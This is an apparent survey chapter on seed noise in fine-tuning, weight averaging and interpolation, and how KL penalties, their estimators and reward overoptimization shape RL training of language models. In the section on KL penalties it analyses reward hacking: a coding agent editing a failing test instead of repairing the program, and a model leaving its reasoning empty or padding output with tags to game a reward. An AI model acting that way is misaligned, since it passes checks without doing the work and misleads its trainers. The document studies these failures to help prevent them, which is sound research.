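Two runs are enough to estimate how much of an update repeats. Let their updates be $\Delta_1=m+\varepsilon_1$ and $\Delta_2=m+\varepsilon_2$, where the drifts are independent and average to zero. In the product $\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2$, every term that contains a drift then has an expected value of zero, so

$$E[\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2]=|m|^2,\qquad E|\Delta_i|^2=|m|^2+v,\qquad \cos\theta\approx\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2+v}.$$

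The cosine of the angle between the two updates is therefore the repeatable share of an update's squared length. It is also the best factor for scaling a single run's update. At a cosine of 0.5, the mean update and the drift are equally long, each about 71 percent as long as the whole update.

All 50 CLIP runs used the same ImageNet photographs, so the cosine counts any quirk of that collection as repeatable.

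In the CLIP models, the angles were smaller for the bias terms and the final classifier than for the large attention and feed-forward matrices, so the updates to the large matrices were noisier. The angles also shrank steadily during training. A run stopped early is closer to its base, but seed noise makes up a larger share of its update. In this experiment, early stopping would therefore have reduced the mean update by a larger factor than it reduced the seed noise. The shrinkage formulas for early stopping do not capture this effect, because they leave out seed noise.

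### Averaging runs and moving toward the base

When we average $N$ runs, the mean update stays the same and the variance of the drift falls to $v/N$. If we also want to move the average toward the base model, the best factor is

$$t=\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2+v/N}=\frac{N\cos\theta}{1+(N-1)\cos\theta}.$$

The merged model puts weight $t$ on the average of the $N$ fine-tuned models and $1-t$ on the base. Jang and colleagues derived the same formula geometrically, by finding the point closest to the center among all combinations of the base and the $N$ models. At a cosine of 0.5, $t$ is 0.5 for one fine-tuned model, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten.

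The following table works out the consequences when $|m|^2=v=1$, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

| | Mean update kept | Drift kept (standard deviation) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| One run, moved halfway to the base | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Average of two runs | 100% | 71% | 0.50 |
| Average of two runs, moved a third of the way to the base | 67% | 47% | 0.33 |
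| Average of ten runs | 100% | 32% | 0.10 |

Moving one run halfway to its base gives the same expected error as averaging two runs, but it also discards half of the intended shift, which averaging preserves. Averaging is therefore selective in the strict sense, though each added model requires another training run. Moving the averaged model toward the base reduces the error again but does not improve the ratio of mean to drift, so trainers who need the full shift should skip this step.

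In the CLIP experiment, combining two runs with the base according to this rule reduced the distance from the center from 9.19 to 7.62. That reduction implies an overall cosine of roughly 0.5, so about half of a single run's squared update was noise. Accuracy barely changed on ImageNet, from 80.2 to 80.3 percent, but rose from 47.8 to 50.4 percent on the shifted sets. Noise removal cannot explain all of that rise, because the 50-model average, with almost no noise left, reached only 48.85 percent. The mean update itself seems to have gone too far for the shifted images. Plots of the test error support this, since the best points for the shifted sets lay on the line between the base model and the center, and much closer to the base for the hardest photographs.

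Like the James–Stein estimator, this is an empirical shrinkage rule. It rests on several assumptions:

- The runs follow one recipe, and their drifts are independent and about equally large.
- The center is the right goal, so any side effect that all runs share counts as signal.
- Points between the models also work well, which can fail if training has carried the runs into separate regions of low error.
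- The cosine is about the same throughout whatever part of the network receives a single factor.

The last assumption made a large difference. Jang and colleagues also tried a version that merges two runs with the base after every pass through the data. It scored 79.7 percent on ImageNet and 46.4 percent on the shifted sets with one cosine for the whole network, and 80.1 and 48.8 percent with a separate cosine for each layer. Separate cosines also let the strength of the pull toward the base vary by layer. With two runs, a layer with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 95 percent of its average update, while a layer with a cosine of 0.3 keeps only 46 percent. If the intended shift lies mostly in layers where the runs agree, the pull removes more drift than shift.

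Trainers could use the same method to set the strength of a penalty. They would make two unregularized pilot runs, compute the cosine for each layer, and raise the penalty on that layer until its update shrinks by the corresponding factor. A penalty applied during training may not act like scaling applied afterwards, so they would still need to repeat the regularized runs and check the spread.

### Earlier work on mixing weights

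The two parts of this rule came from separate papers. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which interpolates between one fine-tuned model and its base. Fine-tuning CLIP raised its accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on shifted sets. Interpolation improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points on the shifted sets over earlier methods, and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. The paper recommends an equal mix when nothing else is known. An equal mix is also best for one run when the cosine is 0.5, but the main WiSE-FT experiments used a larger CLIP model, whose cosine could be different.

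*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged fine-tuned models with each other instead, using 72 CLIP models trained with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings. The best single model scored 80.38 percent on ImageNet and 47.83 percent on the shifted sets, and the average of all 72 scored 79.97 and 51.45. A "greedy soup", which keeps a model only if it doesn't lower accuracy on held-out images, scored 81.03 and 50.75. Averaging two models also helped more when the angle between their updates was wider. This fits the noise account, because a wider angle means more of each update is drift that averaging can cancel.

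But those 72 models differed in their recipes as well as by chance, so the gain could have come from combining different recipes. To test this, Jang and colleagues averaged 20 seeds of one recipe and, separately, 20 seeds of another, which removed the seed noise from each. Interpolating between the two averages did not raise accuracy, although interpolating between single models from a soup had.

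### Interpolation and the alignment tax

Language models often lose some abilities during RL from human feedback, a loss called the *alignment tax*. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it in OpenLLaMA-3B in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They had an instruction-tuned version of the model generate 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the answer with the highest reward, and repeated the cycle. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse.

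They then compared ways to limit the loss: early stopping, penalties on the distance from the starting weights, low-rank adapters, a penalty on changes in the outputs, and interpolation between the weights before and after RL. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Interpolation gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others across a range of settings. In a separate test with PPO, a common RL algorithm, it also did much better than KL penalties of strength 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

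This result shows that a penalty during training can work less well than a simple correction afterwards, even for preserving old abilities, but it is not evidence about noise. Lin and colleagues call their method model averaging, but it mixes one trained model with its starting point instead of averaging repeated runs, so it shrinks the mean update and the drift by the same factor. For PPO, they trained with three seeds and kept the best model, so the comparison does not show how much the methods reduced the spread between runs.

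Interpolation could still improve the trade-off if the reward levels off before the update reaches full size while the losses keep growing. Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the two models rely on partly different features, which are less likely to fail together. They expected the effect to be strongest in the early layers, which handle basic properties of words that every task needs. Interpolating only the first 8 of the 26 layers raised both the reward and the scores on the older tasks. Choosing separate mixing ratios for three blocks of layers improved the trade-off further, much as layer-by-layer factors helped in CLIP.

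Interpolation can also start from a point other than the base. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) mixes the weights of early and late checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, because early checkpoints give more varied answers and late ones are more often right on the first attempt. The mixture was more likely to solve competition mathematics problems within several attempts.

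### Repeated runs of language models

Altaf (2026) tested this directly on language models in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions, Wikipedia articles or Python code, and repeated each run with a different seed and data sample. For every weight matrix, Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions of the two updates on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and random sets score 0.02 to 0.04.

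| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, new seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |

These overlaps show that repeated updates have a real common part, and that in Qwen much of it appears whatever the training data are about. But we can't put the overlaps into the formula for $t$, because they are not cosines. They also don't account for how strong each direction is, and they include only the top 16 directions.

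A second experiment shows that the part that runs share need not be what the trainers wanted. Altaf trained the Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the real runs favored the preferred answer 65 and 74 percent of the time, and the control did so 51 percent of the time. Yet the first real run's overlap was 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with the second real run. This comparison favored the control, which shared its texts and half of its labels with the first run. Even so, the preferences can account for only a small part of the strongest repeatable directions.

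The trainers' own goal is easier to find in behavior. Suppose that some measured behavior changes by $\bar d$ on average over $N$ runs, with standard deviation $s$ between runs. Because $\bar d$ contains some noise itself, we estimate the squared mean change as $\hat m^2=\bar d^2-s^2/N$. The repeatable share is then

$$\frac{\hat m^2}{\hat m^2+s^2}.$$

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with five seeds to strengthen the preference of certain verbs for one grammatical construction. The preference score rose by 0.73 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the repeatable share is 99 percent. Shrinking this change by even a tenth would add more error than it removed. In the control condition, the average change and its standard deviation were both 0.03, so the repeatable share is only about 35 percent. A single scaling factor therefore cannot suit both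 the strong intended shift and the small, noisy change, which a pull toward the base could usefully reduce.

These estimates depend on which sources of variation are measured. In the safety tests by Fraser and colleagues, the seed is the only source of variation under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. When the model samples its answers, sampling adds randomness to that from training, and trainers who ignore this would overestimate the drift. Trainers who report only the error from having a limited number of test questions would underestimate the variation. In the Greek reasoning experiments of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the variation between training runs was about twice that error.

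A single score can also miss drift in the rest of the model's behavior. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares whole output distributions by computing the average KL divergence per token between pretraining runs with different seeds. The runs' predictions converged sooner for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. Applied to fine-tuned models, this measure would express drift in the same unit as a KL penalty.

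### How much of an update can trainers remove?

If part of an update is noise, trainers should be able to delete it without losing the new behavior. RL updates pass this test surprisingly well. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update and scaled it up to the size of the full update. The resulting models kept, on average, about 99 percent of the RL-trained models' reasoning performance. Accuracy was highest when the retained direction was scaled to about 0.7 times the full update's size. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding more directions made almost no difference. Updates from supervised fine-tuning and from distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, were much larger and needed many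 more directions.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual weights instead of directions. RL changed only 5 to 30 percent of them by more than a small tolerance, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed at least 85 percent. Repeating two of the RL runs while training only the weights that had changed the first time produced models that matched or beat the original scores. The set of changed weights was also partly repeatable, with about 60 percent overlap between two seeds, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. But two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions, so this overlap doesn't measure how well the updates agree.

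Some of the apparent sparsity may come from rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues examined weights stored in a 16-bit format, which cannot represent very small changes to a large number. Altaf's first attempts used that format to store the weights during training, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, nearly all changed.

Altaf also edited the update that turns the Qwen3-0.6B base model into its released chat version, and tested the result on grade-school mathematics problems. Deleting the weakest directions, which held 1.1 percent of the update's squared size, had no measurable effect. Deleting enough of the weakest directions to remove 59 percent of the squared size lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The best edit was multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, which raised accuracy from 62.3 to 65.8 percent. But on a set of hard science questions, shrinking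 the whole update further seemed to lower accuracy by about 3 points, though the margin of error included zero.

None of these edits shows that the deleted part was noise. A direction that recurs in every run can have no effect on a mathematics test, yet it might affect the model's tone or its refusals. The gain from a factor of 0.75 could come from reducing a harmful change that every run would share. Compression methods such as DARE and BitDelta, which *Dynamic Base model Shift for Delta Compression* (2025) describes as pruning or quantizing the update, also don't show whether the information they discard is noise.

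A large part of an update cannot be harmless random scatter across all the weights. When Altaf gave the Qwen3-0.6B base model a random update as large as its real one, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. If a large share of a real update varies with the seed, that share probably lies mostly in directions that do little harm to the model's performance.

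### Weight noise and behavior noise

The cosine can be badly misleading for low-rank adapters. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters with 15 seeds on a model that predicts brain activity. Updates from two seeds had a cosine of only 0.026, but the changes in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. This happens because the matrix $A$ in the adapter's product $BA$ starts at random and moves little during training, so each seed confines the update to different directions, and the adapter then learns nearly the same function within them. Applying the rule for $t$ to one such run would keep 2.6 percent of the update and erase almost everything the model had learned.

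*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) found the same pattern in larger CLIP models. Low-rank updates from different seeds had cosines of 0.14 to 0.24, but the changes in how strongly the models associated images with text prompts had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. Trainers should therefore compute the repeatable share for adapters from outputs. Starting every run from the same $A$ would presumably raise the cosine between weights but would also hide any variation caused by the choice of $A$.

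Weight noise can also produce a change in behavior that looks systematic. The CLIP base model scored 48.51 percent on the shifted sets, while the single fine-tuned models scored 46.37 percent, so fine-tuning appeared to lower accuracy by about 2 points. But averaging the fine-tuned models' weights produced a model that scored 48.85 percent. The likely reason is that accuracy falls when the weights move away from the center in any direction, so every run loses accuracy even though each moves in a different direction. Averaging the runs' scores would preserve this drop because it occurs in every run, but averaging their weights removes its cause. So a side effect that recurs across runs doesn't always come from the mean update. Trainers can check by averaging the weights of a few runs and testing the resulting model.

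No amount of averaging removes side effects that come from the mean update, like the chatbot's curtness. Some real side effects hardly vary between seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on two datasets with three seeds each and measured how its internal representations of social groups shifted. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.003. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehavior, also looks hard to remove by choosing among runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

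## What does a KL penalty in reinforcement learning keep and what does it suppress?

Weight averaging requires several training runs, and one RL run can take thousands of GPU hours. A KL penalty works within a single run. The model that maximizes the penalized reward also has an exact formula, so we can calculate which changes the penalty keeps.

### The optimum in closed form

For a given prompt, training maximizes

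$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Multiply each response's base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When we put that into $J$, the base model cancels out:

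$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's actions.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A large $\beta$ weakens the evidence, so the update is modest, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out. With no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and list experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and code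 generation in which RL made the output less fluent or less varied.

For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the formula implies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

Doubling the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ halves every change in log-odds, whether the reward difference behind it reflects what the trainers want or an error in the reward. The penalty therefore can't shrink the unwanted changes in log-odds without shrinking the intended ones by the same factor.

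A KL penalty can selectively suppress changes that earn no reward. If responses $a$ and $b$ earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio of their probabilities, however small the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is. Suppose a chatbot's reward depends only on brevity, and the base model writes one brief answer in Russian for every thousand equally brief ones in English. The optimal policy keeps that ratio. Without a penalty, every mix of languages earns the same reward, so chance events early in training could decide the mix. Here the penalty removes that drift without weakening the intended shift toward brevity.

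Real training may fall well short of this. If the reward function is fixed, the optimum is the same for every seed, so differences between seeds arise during training, and the formula describes only the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence.

Keeping the base model's ratios can also be a drawback. If the base model produces one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the optimal policy tends to concentrate its probability when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse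 to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts only if trainers tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability.

### Overrated responses and rare intentions

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The ordinary one gets a reward of 0, the wanted one gets 1, and an overrated one gets 1.2 because the reward function has a flaw.

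| Response | Reward | Base model | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 53.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Wanted | 1 | 9% | 39.7% | 73.0% | 14.2% |
| Overrated | 1.2 | 1% | 6.6% | 22.1% | 85.8% |

At $\beta=0.5$ the wanted response is 6 times as likely as the overrated one. At $\beta=0.05$ the overrated one is 6 times as likely as the wanted one. The wanted response stays ahead only while

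$$\frac{r_{\text{over}}-r_{\text{want}}}{\beta}<\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{want})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{over})}.$$

If the overrated response earns 0.2 more reward and the base model's odds are 9 to 1 for the wanted response, the wanted response stays more likely only when $\beta$ is above 0.091. The penalty limits how much training worsens these odds but never improves them. The protection comes entirely from the base model's odds, so an overrated response that the base model already gave more often than the wanted one would stay ahead at every $\beta$.

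Rare behavior that the trainers do want faces the same obstacle. To raise a type of response from a base rate $p$ to a rate $q$, the model must move by at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Raising a behavior's probability to 90 percent requires a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from a base rate of 10 percent and about 8.0 nats from a base rate of 0.01 percent. If the behavior's reward is 1 point higher than that of the alternatives and $\beta$ is 0.2, the optimum raises a base rate of 10 percent to 94 percent, but a base rate of 0.01 percent to only 1.5 percent. A response that the base model never gives stays at zero probability regardless of its reward.

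The effect of the KL penalty depends on how rare a response is for its prompt, not on how rare the prompt is, because each prompt has its own optimum.

Raising the behavior's probability from 0.01 percent to 90 percent requires a $\beta$ below 0.088. A penalty that weak would not keep the overrated response in the table less likely than the wanted one, so no single $\beta$ would achieve both. Trainers can avoid this conflict by first teaching the rare behavior with supervised examples, so that it is no longer rare in the reference model.

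### Why the penalty protects sentences better than plans

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-ratio for a whole response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates along the way. The penalty is therefore large for a change that affects many tokens and small for a change that affects one, even if everything after that token depends on it.

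Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test, and the base model edits the test instead of repairing the program in 2 percent of cases. A model that always edits the test diverges from the base model by $\log(1/0.02)=3.9$ nats at the point of decision, and by nothing afterwards if it then writes the edit as the base model would. A slight change of style that adds 0.02 nats per token comes to 16 nats over 800 tokens, and gibberish at 3 nats per token comes to 2,400. With $\beta=0.1$, the gibberish would need 240 points of extra reward to offset the penalty, but always editing the test would need only 0.39. A good change of plan also incurs only a small penalty, as long as the base model sometimes makes it.

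*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that has no answer key and instead rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The easiest way to earn that reward is to change the few tokens of the final answer so that they are always the same. The paper blocks this shortcut by excluding the answer tokens from both the reward signal and the penalty. It then proves that forcing agreement by degrading the reasoning incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that a constant fraction of the tokens each change by some minimum amount, so it doesn't cover a collapse that needs only a few altered tokens.

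Sometimes the model's behavior needs to change at the very tokens that decide the outcome. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then used RL to extend this to eight digits. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to copy a number longer than any it had seen and tended to treat it as a shorter one. A mistake there always led to a wrong answer. Under a standard KL penalty, the probability of choosing correctly at these tokens often rose and then fell back to where it had started.

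The base model was less certain at the critical tokens than elsewhere, so Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the penalty at each token by

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^k,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the base model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy. With $k=10$, for example, a certainty of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.60 and a certainty of 0.82 gives a weight of 0.14. The weighted penalty led to much higher accuracy, and the correct choices at critical tokens remained likely.

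This reduces the loss of intended shift, but it may also allow more drift, because chance could easily push a run either way where the base model is unsure. The weighting can't help where the base model is confidently wrong, because the penalty stays at full strength there. Vassoyan and colleagues caution that their model and task are far simpler than current ones.

### The estimator can change the target

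Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$ be the ratio for a sampled token. The three common estimators are

$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both equal the true reverse KL on average. $K_3$ is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. But training follows the gradient, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient. It also matters whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Adding it to the loss became common with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

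*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient for four combinations and tests them by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems.

| Estimator and place | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Reverse KL penalty | Stable, with the better scores |
| $K_1$ in the loss | No pull at all | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | Wrong gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
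| $K_3$ in the loss | Forward KL penalty at each token | Stable, with lower scores |

The second row follows from the gradient of $K_1$ in the loss, which is $\nabla\log\pi$. Its average over the model's own samples is $\sum\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum\pi=0$, because probabilities add up to 1. The term therefore adds noise to each step without pulling the model in any consistent direction. In the Llama runs, training was unstable at strengths of 0.05, 0.3 and 1 but not at 0.1, an irregular pattern that suggests chance played a part.

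When $K_3$ is used in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, it multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ by $1-\rho$ for each sampled token, whereas a true reverse KL penalty would multiply it by $-\log\rho$. The multiplier is 0.999 instead of 6.9 for a token that has become 1,000 times likelier than under the base model, and −999 instead of −6.9 for one that has become 1,000 times less likely. The GRPO form therefore only weakly discourages new behavior that was rare in the base model, but strongly discourages losing old behavior.

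In the three-response example, where each response can stand for a single token, the optimum is no longer $\pi^*$ but

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\mu-r(y)},$$

with $\mu$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the ordinary response gets 37 percent, the wanted one 21 percent and the overrated one 42 percent. Reverse KL at the same strength had put the wanted response 6 times ahead of the overrated one. GX-Chen and colleagues make the general point that choosing forward or reverse KL determines which family of target distributions the training can have.

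Shah and colleagues compared the two stable combinations at $\beta=0.05$. On a competition mathematics test, Qwen scored 64.0 percent with $K_1$ in the reward and 61.3 percent with $K_3$ in the loss. The advantage was larger on college science questions, which the training had not covered. Qwen scored 50.8 against 42.9 percent in physics and 64.7 against 52.5 percent in biology. For Llama, the advantage was larger in mathematics. These comparisons hold $\beta$ fixed, but not how far the model moves from the base model. Weaker penalties gave higher scores with both combinations, so $K_3$ in the loss could score lower partly because it restrains the model more at the same $\beta$.

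The gradient can be corrected in several ways. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that when the samples come from the current model, $K_2$ in the loss has the right average gradient at each token, even though its value is wrong. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Kimi team used a $K_2$ penalty, while the REINFORCE++ algorithm puts a per-token penalty in the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps $K_3$ but multiplies it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Without this factor, tokens that were much less likely under the current model than under the reference model received unbounded weights, and the resulting noisy updates gradually degraded the model's output.

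A better estimate of the KL divergence can also reduce the noise that the penalty adds. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* introduces an estimator whose variance is never higher than that of $K_1$. In an experiment on controlling the sentiment of generated text, the new estimator made training more stable and more often produced models with the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

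### Should reasoning models have a KL penalty?

Developers who drop the penalty give two main reasons. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced the algorithm Dr. GRPO, argues that when a rule checks the final answer, the model no longer needs to stay near the text that a learned reward model was trained on, which was one of Stiennon and colleagues' reasons for the penalty. Setting $\beta$ to zero also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

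DAPO, which removes the KL penalty, raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, to 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for plain GRPO. But the paper's breakdown assigns all 20 points to five other changes, so the result isn't evidence that removing the penalty helped. DAPO also keeps clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can change in one round of updates before the objective stops rewarding further change. At the usual setting, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.01 is 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective upper limit. DAPO loosened the upper limit to give rare tokens more room. Clipping measures change from the model that generated the latest batch of answers, so it slows movement away from the base model without bounding the total.

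Others needed the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing it easily led to collapse, and a $\beta$ of just 0.0001 prevented this. The model still gamed the rules, for example by leaving its reasoning section empty and, after the developers added a reward for length, by padding the response with extra formatting tags.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also uses $\beta=0.0001$, in a recipe known as ProRL. It notes that arguments for removing the penalty often concern raw base models, whereas NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason coherently. NVIDIA found that a small penalty kept this model's training stable and its answers varied. Over about 16,000 GPU hours, the full recipe improved average scores by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

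A penalty this weak can hardly work by changing the optimum. At $\beta=0.0001$, a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to offset base odds of 22,000 to 1. The penalty more likely helps by stabilizing training. Shah and colleagues saw something similar when the model trained on answers written by much older versions of itself, a common way to keep hardware busy. Training was unstable without a penalty, and either stable combination at $\beta=0.005$ fixed it. This is good evidence that a weak penalty can prevent a run from failing, but we can't infer from it how much the penalty narrows the differences between runs that succeed.

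ProRL's other main feature is a moving reference. As a run continues, the KL term can dominate the loss and stall learning. When scores stopped improving or got worse, NVIDIA replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. If each stage reaches its optimum, $n$ stages at strength $\beta$ lead to the same target as one stage at $\beta/n$. In the three-response example, ten stages at $\beta=0.5$ would produce the result in the $\beta=0.05$ column, where the overrated response is far ahead. Each reset also makes the run's accumulated drift part of the new reference, so the penalty then discourages later training from undoing it.

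The way training approaches a target can still affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reference resets with a schedule that had the same theoretical target but kept the original reference and lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. The schedule did better than a fixed $\beta$, but resets did better still. The paper attributes this to the fresh reference, which keeps the model near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous stage.

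*DeepSeek-V3.2* takes a middle position, reporting that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. The odds condition would suggest this, because checking answers in mathematics leaves less room for overrated responses. A strong penalty then has less to protect against and mainly holds back the intended shift.

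*DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that use tools, keeps the KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialists with GRPO, at settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, and then replaces the final mixed-RL stage with distillation. During distillation, the final model generates its own answers and is trained to minimize its reverse KL from more than ten specialist teachers. The developers compute this divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token, because estimates from sampled tokens had high variance and often made training unstable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the same sequence of supervised training, RL and distillation, and attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments.

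With this kind of distillation, the KL term pulls the model toward teachers that already have the intended shift, so it no longer opposes that shift. However, the final model can also acquire any drift that arose in a teacher's own training.

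## Does a KL penalty hold back errors in the reward?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so trainers optimize a *proxy reward*, such as the score of a model trained on human comparisons. As RL continues, the proxy score keeps rising, but the quality trainers wanted often rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, or *reward hacking* when the model exploits a particular flaw in the reward. The KL penalty is the usual defense. At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, it limits how far training can shift the odds from a wanted response toward an overrated one. Experimental results are mixed on whether it protects real runs better than stopping early does.

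### Measuring the gap between proxy and gold

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

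They used RL and also *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to the starting score at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, or 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward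 model.

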